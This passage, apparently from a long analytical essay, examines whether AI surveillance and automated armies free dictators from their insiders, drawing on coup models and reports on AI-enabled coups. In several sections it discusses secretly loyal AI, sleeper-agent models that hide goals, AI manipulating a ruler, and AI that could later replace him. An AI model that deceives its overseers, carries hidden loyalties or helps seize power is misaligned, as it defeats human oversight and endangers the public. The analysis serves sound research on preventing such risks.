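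Even in China, the public can surprise the leadership. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points to the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, which grew over months despite heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

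### The few studies that reach insiders

Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression keeps regimes in power. They counted 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, leaving out foreign invasions. The usual risk of collapse in a given year was 3.7 per cent. Regimes that scored one unit higher on the index had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, but this result was not statistically significant with two other standard methods. When a regime increased its own use of digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed.

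Even a strong result would have been weak evidence about coups, because coups ended only roughly four of the regimes that fell in those years, or about 9 per cent. A coup that replaces the leader but keeps the regime, as in 1964, does not count as a collapse.

AI surveillance also does not explain the long decline in coups that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz documented, because their figures end in 2012, when few police forces had facial recognition.

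The most direct evidence on elites comes from *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez 2026), a conference paper on 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. The paper compares each regime before and after it adopted AI surveillance, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, and adjusts for worldwide trends. After adoption, ruling coalitions tended to be smaller, ruling parties more united around the leader, and power more personal. Ruling parties' local branches grew stronger, and opposition parties held fewer seats in the legislature.

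This pattern is what we would expect if monitoring stopped insiders from organising. Martínez Pérez argues that elites who know they can be watched hide their opinions and talk less to one another, so they cannot bargain as a group. But a ruler who is already concentrating power has reason to buy surveillance technology, so the same pattern would appear even if the technology did nothing. The paper does not measure coups, and unity is hard to interpret because a frightened party and a contented one can look much the same from outside.

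*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) examines online disinformation in 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014. Rulers whose regimes used more of it were more likely to survive in office. Yoo and Moon argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and deter or silence his rivals in the elite. It may also have helped rulers with the public, and their survival alone does not show which effect mattered. Spreading disinformation about rivals is also a different practice from monitoring their messages.

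*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026), a review of research, has the same imbalance. It starts from the point that rulers need credible information about what elites intend, but the effects it describes are mainly on citizens, journalists and activists.

*Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a study of the public in Kazakhstan, found that surveillance makes people with access to foreign or alternative media censor themselves most, because they know how far their views differ from the official line. Nobody appears to have tested whether ministers and generals, who are among the best-informed people in a country, react in the same way. If they do, a ruler who monitors them closely may catch more plots but hear less of the truth about his army or his economy.

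### Who does the watching?

A ruler needs someone to run his surveillance system, and that person may learn as much about him as about his enemies. Semichastny used such a position against Khrushchev, and in 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a private dinner.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials under Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, had run a wiretapping operation that picked up a telephone call to Hu Jintao, then China's leader. The equipment was officially for fighting crime and keeping order. A ruler who gives such tools to provinces and ministries also gives his subordinates a way to spy on one another and on him.

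A ruler could instead keep the surveillance tools in one place, but then he would depend heavily on whoever ran them. Digital systems may make this person more dangerous, because a single administrator can search or delete records that once filled a building and needed hundreds of clerks. But the ruler can also give a second agency a copy of the data, much as Saddam Hussein had several services report to him separately, and software can record who looked at which file. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the ruler sets up the system.

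The equipment can also outlast the ruler who bought it. In March 2026, two months after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Iria Puyosa and Andrés Azpúrua reported in DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* series that Venezuela's surveillance system remained fully operational. Insiders who plan a coup can expect to inherit the surveillance system, which is more valuable to them the better it works.

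### Purges in China's high command

China is the obvious place to look for an effect on insiders, because it has some of the world's most advanced surveillance and its leader has removed an unusually large number of senior officers.

Most of what we know about digital monitoring of Chinese officials concerns the lower ranks. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that censors often leave posts about local corruption on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, so that the leadership can see how local officials are performing. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described an experimental system called Zero Trust, which searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unexplained transfers of property. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but had run in only about 30 counties and cities. Some of these had already switched it off, so officials evidently still had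 enough influence, at least locally, to resist being watched.

The Chinese authorities have announced purges of top military officers without disclosing the methods used. In October 2022 six senior officers joined Xi on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. One of them, Li Shangfu, lost his post as defence minister a year later. In October 2025 the party expelled Miao Hua, who had overseen political work in the armed forces, and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi with one colleague on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, who had led the military's anti-corruption investigators.

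The official accusations were mainly of corruption, but the army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's final authority over the military. No public evidence shows whether intercepted messages or data searches helped bring down any of these men. Party investigators have other methods, including long secret interrogations, and Stalin destroyed his high command with informers and paper files.

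The purges are good evidence that China's generals could not, or would not, act together to protect one another, but they do little to show that surveillance was the reason. Xi had already spent a decade weakening the collective leadership he inherited, and the officers may have stayed passive because each hoped to be spared.

Xi had also approved all six appointments. If he was monitoring these officers closely in 2022, he either missed what he later held against them or knew about it and did not mind. More information might lead a ruler to purge more people, because monitoring also turns up bribes and complaints that have nothing to do with a plot. A ruler who reacts to all of them may give loyal officers a reason to fear him.

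### New allies in the AI industry

Technology could also help a ruler against his insiders by giving him new supporters. The political scientist José Kaire made this argument about China in an interview in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026). The argument extends his research on what happened when dictatorships opened their economies. Party officials and officers feared that newly rich outsiders would dilute their influence. Rulers often reassured these insiders by cracking down on the opposition where the insiders were strong, but had no need to where they were weak.

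A new source of wealth can also let a ruler bring in allies of his own. Kaire notes that one of Xi's closest associates leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the AI sector. The state promotes firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If executives owe their success to Xi, they could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with established elites. Kaire cautions, "I do not think we know yet how far that goes".

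Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence for the first step of the argument, that political contracts make AI firms more successful. They studied facial-recognition firms that won police contracts in places with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms were producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Such firms have an interest in the regime's survival. But the contracts came from local governments, so the firms do not necessarily owe anything to Xi personally. Many of their products would also sell under another leader, which gives them less reason to take risks for Xi.

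It is also unclear what these new allies could do for Xi in a crisis. AI executives can supply money, expertise and surveillance tools, which may help him against a rival in the party or a provincial government. But they do not command troops, so if officers moved against him, he would still need other officers to stop them.

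## If AI replaced soldiers and officials, who could still remove the ruler?

A colonel who joins a coup can bring his regiment only if its soldiers obey him. If machines replaced them, the soldiers would lose their influence, but the colonel might gain some because he would no longer have to persuade anyone below him. Automation could therefore weaken some of the people a ruler depends on and strengthen others. Automation has also gone much further in some kinds of work than in others.

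### Workers and taxpayers

As of late 2026, AI systems can do a good deal of computer work but much less manual work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

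A ruler would need machines that could repair power lines, bring in the harvest and maintain one another before he could do without workers altogether, but he could weaken workers long before that. A strike hurts him only while he cannot replace the strikers, so machines that kept the ports and power stations running would make strikes much less effective. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* gives Tunisia as an example of the leverage organised workers have had. The General Labour Union there was strong and independent enough to press the new regime to become democratic.

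Taxpayers have leverage because a government that depends on tax revenue needs people to earn money and pay taxes. Forethought's report compares AI to oil. Governments funded by natural resources often become less accountable to their citizens, and large revenues from taxing AI companies could have the same effect.

Oil states also show that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still have to fear his insiders. In June 1995, Crown Prince Hamad bin Khalifa of Qatar took power from his father, the emir, who was abroad. Because Qatar relied on oil and gas revenue, the emir hardly needed his subjects' taxes, but he still needed his relatives and officers to stay loyal while he was away.

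### Soldiers and police

Ukraine has automated much of its front line because it is short of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front that machines increasingly hold. Ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Some of the robots can attack on their own, according to *Ukraine Uses More Than 1,000 Robots a Day* (Hanzha, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger robot assault, which Russian drones defeated.

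An attack with no soldiers on the battlefield still needs soldiers elsewhere to control it. In *War by Other Means* (2026), John Severini describes a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of machines overran Russian positions with no Ukrainians present. Soldiers piloted the machines from a distance, an approach that has moved many Ukrainians out of danger. Most such systems need a radio link, which the enemy can jam, or a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range.

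Fully autonomous weapons are rarer, though both sides have used them and they have killed people. Vision of Humanity, citing the Global Peace Index 2026, reports a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that ratio, fifty operators could control 10,000. Doing this in battle would be much harder, but a ruler who relied on fifty operators would have far fewer people to keep loyal than one who relied on 10,000 soldiers.

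The United States plans to put its autonomous weapons under a separate headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands direct American forces in a region or in a particular kind of operation. The target date for the new command to begin operating is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

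The plan is good evidence that the Pentagon considers unmanned weapons important enough for a four-star officer, but much weaker evidence that the United States could fight without people, since the services must set up careers in robotics under the same memo. A dictator might also hesitate to copy the plan, because it is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and rulers who fear coups usually divide their forces. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also have its own component command, though, which would spread control a little.

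Unlike soldiers attacking a trench, police controlling a city have to search homes, question people and tell rioters from bystanders, sometimes for months. GIGA, a German research institute, thinks AI cannot yet fully replicate the professional judgement of trained soldiers but may soon be able to.

The more killing a ruler will accept, the less judgement he needs from his police. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would refuse, and that rulers may find mass protests easy to ignore. One reader replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another pointed out that the disagreement depends on that willingness. A ruler who wants a productive, taxpaying city needs careful police, but one who wants only the mine could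 manage with much cruder machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that soldiers' leverage also protects the public, because a government that depends on soldiers cannot do too much harm to the people they come from. Ceaușescu fell once his army refused to keep using force against protesters, but an automated army would have had no relatives among them and would not have refused.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders in an arms race will replace human operators because machines are faster and may be cheaper. Preparing for war could therefore remove soldiers' ability to refuse orders, even if the ruler never pushed for the change.

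### Clerks and informers

A regime can automate much of its surveillance and paperwork with fairly ordinary technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares government AI systems across regime types, finds that mass data collection and overreliance on automation can support authoritarian rule even when the AI is neither advanced nor very accurate. A secret police force willing to arrest innocent people can tolerate many false alarms.

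Software can read far more messages than a large network of informers, but an informer at the kitchen table can still hear what people say after they put their phones away. To replace informers completely, the regime would need microphones or cameras almost everywhere. Clerks are easier to replace where the records are already digital, though someone still has to decide what to do when the records are wrong.

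Clerks can resist a ruler by delaying an order, losing a file or telling a journalist. Forethought's report notes that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could enforce existing laws selectively against his opponents, without relying on officials who might object.

But subordinates also warn rulers about plots. Galyukov, who tried to warn Khrushchev in 1964, was the chief bodyguard of Nikolai Ignatov, one of the plotters, and had noticed whom Ignatov was meeting. If Ignatov's guards, drivers and secretaries had been machines that obeyed only Ignatov, Khrushchev would have had no such informant. A ruler could have his ministers' machines send him reports, but he would then depend on whoever set up the reporting.

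### Commanders and ministers

AI already helps senior officers plan. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and game out battlefield situations. Claude ran inside Maven, a decision-making platform that the software company Palantir supplies. To replace the officers, an AI system would also have to choose the strikes, and the ruler would have to trust it to do so.

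As long as the ruler keeps human commanders, automating the ranks below them probably makes them more dangerous to him. When Major al-Atta attempted his coup in Sudan, other officers refused to join him. With autonomous tanks, he would not have needed crews, although other commanders could still have sent tanks against him. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues more generally that traditional coups need many human conspirators, while a small group could carry one out with highly advanced AI.

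Smaller plots are also easier to hide. At the 5 per cent risk per plotter used in the earlier example, a plot of two would stay secret 90 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a plot of twelve.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that the plotters would not need the whole army either, because a minority of the forces can carry out a coup if the rest do nothing. He imagines an automated army in which 10 per cent of the machines secretly follow the plotters and the other 90 per cent default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A rule intended to keep machines out of politics would then help whoever moved first.

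### The people who build and run the systems

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines starts to depend on engineers and suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that states remain legally accountable for military action but increasingly rely on companies for computing power, AI models and data systems. Severini goes further, arguing that the leverage citizens once had as soldiers is passing to the firms that make the machines.

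Severini's examples show that suppliers can cause a government serious trouble. Elon Musk denied Ukraine use of his Starlink satellite network in waters off Crimea. During the Iran war of 2026, Musk's company SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling unmanned weapons, and the cost of each drone doubled. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its relationship with the Pentagon broke down, as CIGI recounts. But the American military kept using Anthropic's Claude in its strikes on Iran. In each case a company could obstruct a government or charge it more, but that is far from being able to remove it. Severini notes that members of the elite have so far coordinated little on such matters.

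A government could nationalize a troublesome supplier, but Severini thinks this would often destroy the firm's ability to innovate, because its staff might leave for a competitor. That argument is weaker in a dictatorship, where the ruler can close the border and imprison the owner. He has less power over a foreign supplier, and if he imports his AI systems, he may also have to stay on good terms with another government.

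The engineers and officials who work most closely with the machines may be better placed to take control of them than their employers are. Filan asks whether an admiral might make robot soldiers loyal to himself instead of the president. Davidson replies that the people who buy the systems and set up their software are more likely to have the opportunity. They could become regime insiders without anyone noticing, much as Stalin gained influence in 1922 from a post that looked like office work.

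### Whose orders would the machines follow?

Forethought's report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer systems. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought this was far beyond existing systems. As of late 2026, AI has come much closer in some of these fields, particularly attacking computer systems. Davidson and his coauthors use "coup" more broadly than Svolik does, to include a head of state using AI to remove the remaining limits on his power. In a dictatorship, this would be personalization.

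The first danger they describe is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president could argue that, as commander-in-chief, he is entitled to have military AI follow his orders. In a crisis he might get his way before anyone had settled what the systems should do when his orders were illegal. Such a workforce would strengthen an existing ruler, and a dictator would face less opposition to creating one than an elected president would. Davidson told Filan that he considers the risk very large in China and Russia, because their leaders have taken perhaps half the necessary steps. His best hope there is that other powerful people will see the danger in time and outmanoeuvre the ruler.

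The second danger is AI that secretly serves someone other than the ruler. A system could appear to work for the army while advancing the interests of whoever had its loyalty built in. According to Forethought, this person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, but could also be a government official. A secretly loyal AI could help make later generations of AI loyal to the same person, including those that design weapons. A rival inside the regime could then control an army that the ruler believed was his own.

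The rival would have the harder task, however, because he would have to hide what he had done from every later inspection, while a ruler can demand loyal machines openly. Davidson also notes that a real military would use hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, and that nobody knows whether one person could secretly control them all.

The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If a few people had a system far better at strategy and cyber operations than anything their opponents could use, they might out-plan everyone else, take over weapons that others control, or build weapons of their own. A ruler could be one of these people. But the head of an AI programme would probably understand a new system's abilities before the ruler did, and might be able to hide them from him.

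*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds that a dictator could cement his power with robot police and soldiers, but that the same robots could help people at the companies that built them, or foreign enemies who gained control of them, to seize power.

Even perfectly obedient machines would not necessarily protect the ruler. Suppose an automated army obeys whoever is the lawful commander-in-chief. In October 1964 it would have obeyed Khrushchev until the Central Committee voted to remove him, and Brezhnev afterward. The plotters would have needed to win the vote and enter the result in the system, without worrying about a loyal general in the Moscow military district. A ruler could have the machines obey him by name instead, but he would still depend on the people who maintained and updated them.

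### Could the AI become the dangerous subordinate?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictator may have to fear the AI systems themselves. In the interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, published by Spotmedia, he says dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies, whereas in a regime where one man decides everything, it would have to manipulate only him.

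In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at four in the morning to warn him that his defence minister is about to have him killed. It asks for permission to strike first. The dictator may die if he ignores a true warning, but if he always believes the warnings, the algorithm in effect decides who serves in his government. Harari said in a separate conversation that the only thing still missing is for leaders to trust the algorithm enough.

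*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) supports part of this argument. A ruler controls human subordinates partly by threatening them, but he cannot put an AI agent on trial or send it to prison. The pay and punishment that keep allies loyal in Boix and Svolik's model would not obviously work on software.

Software also has no career to advance and no family to enrich, so it may never give a ruler the usual reasons for fear. The argument that it could still remove him depends on whether its training can go wrong in ways he does not notice. A ruler who knew his AI was unreliable would be foolish to give it an army. Davidson worries about a ruler who wrongly believes his AI is loyal and uses it to stop depending on other people, only for the AI to replace him later.

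Harari's claim cannot yet be tested, because no AI system has removed a ruler. It seems most plausible for an established autocracy, where nobody dares to contradict the ruler. In a contested autocracy, the defence minister's colleagues, as well as the ruler, would have to believe an algorithm's accusation against him, and they might suspect that they were next. A ruler could protect himself by checking one system against another, as Saddam did with his rival security services, provided that the two systems did not have the same fault.

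### Fewer people to watch

If fewer people can remove a ruler, he also has fewer people to watch and pay. Suppose each senior commander has a 10 per cent chance of being ready to join a coup in a given year, and that closer monitoring and better pay could reduce this to 2 per cent. The table uses these invented numbers to show the chance that enough commanders are ready at the same time.

| Who could overthrow the ruler | Risk if each is 10% likely to turn | Risk if each is 2% likely to turn |
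|---|---|---|
| Any five of twenty commanders | 4.3% | Under 0.01% |
| Any one of four controllers | 34% | 7.8% |
| Any two of four controllers | 5.2% | 0.2% |

A ruler who replaces twenty commanders with four people who control the machines, each able to act alone, raises his risk from 4.3 to 34 per cent. Even if he then concentrates on those four and makes each of them five times less likely to turn, his risk is still 7.8 per cent, higher than when he started. He becomes much safer only if he also ensures that no controller can act without another.

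Forethought's report recommends that democracies adopt a similar rule, under which no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A dictator could apply this rule to everyone except himself. So whether automation makes insiders more dangerous may depend less on how many there are than on how many would have to act together to overthrow him.

The calculation assumes that commanders turn against the ruler independently and can find one another safely. But a ruler who starts arresting his ministers may frighten all of them at once, which would make the first and third arrangements more dangerous than they look. Fear of informers would have the opposite effect, because five plotters have more trouble finding one another than two do.

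The money saved on soldiers has a similarly mixed effect. A ruler who no longer pays 100,000 soldiers can make the four people who control the AI extremely rich. But each of them can demand a great deal, since he is hard to replace and could do enormous damage. A challenger who expects to inherit the same savings can also offer them more.

Even if insiders can still remove the ruler, the public may gain very little. Coups rarely lead to democracy even now, and automation could reduce the pressure on the new rulers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. It might have stayed in power if it had had AI to replace the people who refused.

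The new leaders who lifted Khrushchev's restrictions on private plots in 1964 needed the country's farmers. Leaders who took over a country run by machines could still fear one another and share power carefully among themselves, but they would have much less reason to make such concessions to anyone else.

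## Could AI free a ruler from his inner circle as well?

A ruler who has replaced his soldiers and clerks with machines still has to trust whoever controls the machines. He could try to end that dependence by having the machines take orders only from him. If this worked, no secret police chief could change sides and take the ruler's bodyguards with him, and insiders could no longer restrain him by threatening a coup.

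### The case for a ruler without allies

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that someone who seizes power may need human supporters at first, but could later replace all of them, "including their closest allies", with loyal AI. He could then act entirely as he wished. He might stay in power indefinitely, because the AI would go on pursuing his goals.

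The argument makes sense because machines could do some of the work insiders do for a ruler. Khrushchev relied on insiders to pass on his orders, but a ruler with an automated state could send an order to a million machines at once and receive their reports without a ministry in between.

*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, made an earlier and more modest version of the argument. It pointed out that a leader does not have to give autonomous weapons a share of the country's wealth. He could also use them to frighten, rather than pay, the members of his winning coalition, which is selectorate theory's name for the supporters a leader needs. In this version, the insiders keep their posts but lose most of their bargaining power.

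Davidson and his coauthors assume that AI has superhuman skill at planning and weapons design and can do physical work by controlling robots. They note broad disagreement about when such AI will exist, but say that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years of their 2025 report. They do not assume that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, since even machines that only pretended to be loyal could put a ruler in power for a time.

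Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses a similar danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about fully autonomous weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Whether a handful of people or only one controls the drones may hardly matter to the public, but it matters a great deal to a dictator. If he is one of five people who can command the drones, the other four can use them against him.

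### Two thresholds

Boix and Svolik's model helps show how much a ruler would have to automate. As before, suppose that a country's power totals ten points and that governing takes six (κ = 0.6). The ruler starts with two points (λ = 0.2), and the country's notables have the other eight. Whenever a machine that obeys only the ruler replaces people who answered to a notable, the ruler takes over some of that notable's power.

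Once the ruler has more than four points, everyone else together has fewer than six, so no coalition can govern without him. His allies then cannot replace him, although he still needs some of them. He can govern alone only when he has more than six.

| Ruler's points | Everyone else's points | Could the others govern without him? | Could he govern without them? | Share of the others' power that must refuse to help him before he cannot govern |
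|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Yes | No | Over 50% |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | No | Over 57% |
| 4 | 6 | Only if they all unite | No | Over 67% |
| 5 | 5 | No | No | Over 80% |
| 7 | 3 | No | Yes | Refusal cannot stop him |

The last two rows extend Boix and Svolik's published model, which assumes that λ is below 1 − κ (four points here).

If machines take over a fraction a of the notables' power, the ruler's share rises from λ to λ + a(1 − λ). A ruler who starts with two points out of ten has four after machines take over a quarter of the notables' power, and six after they take over half. The threat of a coup could therefore end while others still held three-quarters of their former power. The ruler might still need thousands of officers, engineers and officials without having to fear that they would replace him.

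When the ruler holds between four and six points, insiders can still stop him from governing by refusing to work, but only if they withhold more than four points in total. That threshold stays the same as he gains points, while they have fewer left to withhold. A ruler with five points needs only one of the other five, so he can go to whichever general or minister asks for the least. Refusing to work also doesn't put anyone else in office, so those who refuse gain nothing unless he gives in. They may be able to bargain over their pay, but they have no good way to punish him if he later breaks the agreement.

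The first threshold also depends on κ. If a country is so hard to run that governing takes eight points, a ruler becomes irreplaceable at two but cannot govern alone until he has eight. If governing takes just over five, both thresholds are close to five. Automation might lower κ by making it easier to run a country against the wishes of part of its elite. The ruler would then need less power to govern alone but more to be safe from replacement, because a rival coalition would also find it easier to govern.

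A machine adds to the ruler's power only if it would obey him in a crisis. Suppose he believes he has five points of power, three of them from machines, but machines worth two points would obey the engineer who maintains them instead. He has only three points, and the others have enough to replace him. His allies may not know this either, and if they believe he is past the threshold, they may never try.

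### Would the allies strike first?

Allies who see a ruler building a force loyal only to him have a reason to remove him before it is ready. Boix and Svolik's formula for a coup's chance of success shows how quickly they could lose their opportunity. Suppose a challenger's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, failed plotters suffer a harsh punishment of 1.5, and the ruler has stopped paying his allies. A coup then has a 75 per cent chance of success when he has two points, 50 per cent when he has three, 30 per cent when he has three and a half, and zero when he has four.

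Boix and Svolik expect such a shift in power to cause instability. If the old bargain breaks down and the two sides cannot agree on a new one, the ruler cheats his allies every year and they stay only until a better challenger appears, so the model predicts frequent changes of leader. A ruler who is automating his army may therefore be in more danger on the way to four points than he was before he began. Councils and legislatures can preserve the bargain through some shifts in power that would otherwise end it, so he would do well to keep holding council meetings while he automates.

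However, the allies may not recognise what he is doing. Dismissing a popular general is a fairly clear warning, but a new drone brigade could be a sensible response to a war or a shortage of recruits. As in Svolik's account of personalization, allies who are unsure will hesitate to risk their lives over what could be a false alarm.

Automation also makes a ruler's move to sole command almost invisible, because his allies can count robots but cannot easily see who has the authority to command them. He could leave the army's machines under joint command for years, then change the permissions overnight and go from two points to five. His allies would do better to demand a share of control over the command system before the machines arrive. They would not need a coup to do this. Colombia's officers stopped Rojas Pinilla from founding a party just by confronting him together.

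Such demands are dangerous for whoever makes them first, and the ruler can divide his allies by automating one institution at a time. A police chief who fears the army may welcome robots replacing its best regiments, just as Zinoviev and Kamenev welcomed Trotsky's fall from power.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including some of today's elites. But she does not count on the losers to unite in time, because people facing a terrible outcome have not reliably become sensible in the past. She expects powerful actors to rely less on robot armies than on softer methods, such as giving others what they want in return for being left alone.

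Hadshar was talking mostly about companies and governments in countries like the United States. Insiders in a dictatorship are fewer and better informed than the general public, and many have seen what happens to colleagues who wait too long to act. She also notes that AI tools that help people coordinate would help people plan a coup. In a dictatorship, such tools could help insiders as well as the ruler, as long as he wasn't monitoring how the insiders used them.

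### Does speed help the ruler?

At present, a ruler can hardly build a private army in secret. Building one takes many people a long time, and Davidson and his coauthors expect that others would notice and stop him long before the army could challenge the national military. They think advanced AI could remove this protection. A single project's AI systems might do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world could do in a decade, and automated factories would have no workers who might reveal the plan. A head of state could also misuse the procurement system to acquire a personal guard.

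The table gives a rough estimate of the ruler's chance of avoiding removal by insiders until he passes the first threshold. His chance depends on how quickly he gets there and whether his allies suspect anything. If they suspect nothing, the table uses the rough average from Svolik's data, one removal by insiders every 22 years. If they are alarmed, it uses a higher risk of 3 per cent a month, which is an invented figure.

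| Time needed to pass the first threshold | Chance of survival if allies suspect nothing | Chance of survival if allies are alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 99% | 91% |
| One year | 95% | 69% |
| Five years | 79% | 16% |

Automating quickly makes a ruler safer whether or not his allies are alarmed, but a five-year programme that doesn't worry them is safer than a one-year programme that does. A ruler who cannot automate quickly is therefore safer automating slowly and openly, for reasons his allies accept. He is in most danger if he alarms them early and then has to wait years for the machines.

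Fast automation also forces the ruler to rely on the few people who understand the new systems, with little time to check their work. If they control the machines, fast automation may help them take power instead of him. Slow automation gives the older elite more time to obtain vetoes and learn how the command system works. But they may also retire in that time, and their successors may never have commanded human soldiers who could act without the ruler's permission.

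A ruler can also choose when to act. The rulers in Sudduth's study tended to purge officers when a coup was unlikely to succeed. Similarly, a ruler might change the machines' permissions after defeating a plot, when his surviving allies were frightened and had little chance of resisting.

### Could he know whom the machines obey?

Before dismissing his last human allies, a ruler would want to be sure the machines were loyal. He could not learn this from ordinary tests, because a system that secretly served a rival would obey him in every drill until the rival told it to stop. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

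Davidson and his coauthors recommend audits for such hidden loyalties. Auditors should be able to examine the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and a detailed history of changes to it. Even then, they might miss a hidden loyalty if the people who planted it had much better AI than the auditors did.

Few dictators could do such an audit themselves. A ruler who hired experts would have to trust them. They would become insiders with unusual power over him, because they could approve a disloyal system or condemn a loyal one. He could have one AI system inspect another, but he would first need a reason to trust the inspector. Buying systems from several competing suppliers would help, as long as the suppliers did not collude or copy each other.

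In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar points out that hidden loyalties might sometimes protect people from a government. A well-meaning company could secretly build in a way to deactivate its systems if the government tried to use them to seize power, and a thorough audit would remove this protection along with more sinister hidden loyalties. In a dictatorship, an engineer or general might keep a similar way to deactivate the systems for his own safety.

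A secret switch could bring a ruler down, but it would not restrain him beforehand, because he would not know about it. If the engineer revealed the switch, the ruler would try to remove it. If he only suspected there was one, he might behave more carefully, but he might also arrest all his engineers. A switch that he knew about and could not remove would restrain him much better, which is one reason for insiders to insist on joint control at the start.

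A ruler might not need to be certain that the machines are loyal, because his human allies are dangerous too. If insiders remove a ruler once every 22 years on average, he has about a 60 per cent chance of falling to them within 20 years. He might still prefer machines if he thought there was a 30 per cent chance that they secretly served someone else. If he can't reliably verify their loyalty, his rivals have an opportunity, but he may automate anyway.

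### Would he still need advice?

Even a ruler whose machines obeyed him perfectly would have to decide what orders to give, and dictators often decide badly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate danger to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose later, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, disasters that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

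An AI adviser might be highly competent without wanting the ruler's job. If it were really loyal, the ruler would no longer face the choice between good advice and safety that Egorov and Sonin describe.

The ruler would still have to accept the advice. Hitler and Saddam had people who knew better and did not listen to them. If a ruler keeps replacing AI advisers that disagree with him, he will end up with one that agrees. He also has no time to read about every province and regiment, so AI systems would have to decide most matters without him. As he left more decisions to them, he would know less about what they were doing in his name.

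A ruler's need for advice does not by itself give insiders much power over him. An adviser he can ignore may influence him but cannot remove him. Advisers can constrain him only if they also control something he cannot replace, for example because they alone understand how to keep the weapons working. A badly advised ruler may well fall to a foreign army, as Saddam eventually did, but his insiders would not have restrained him.

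### Illness and death

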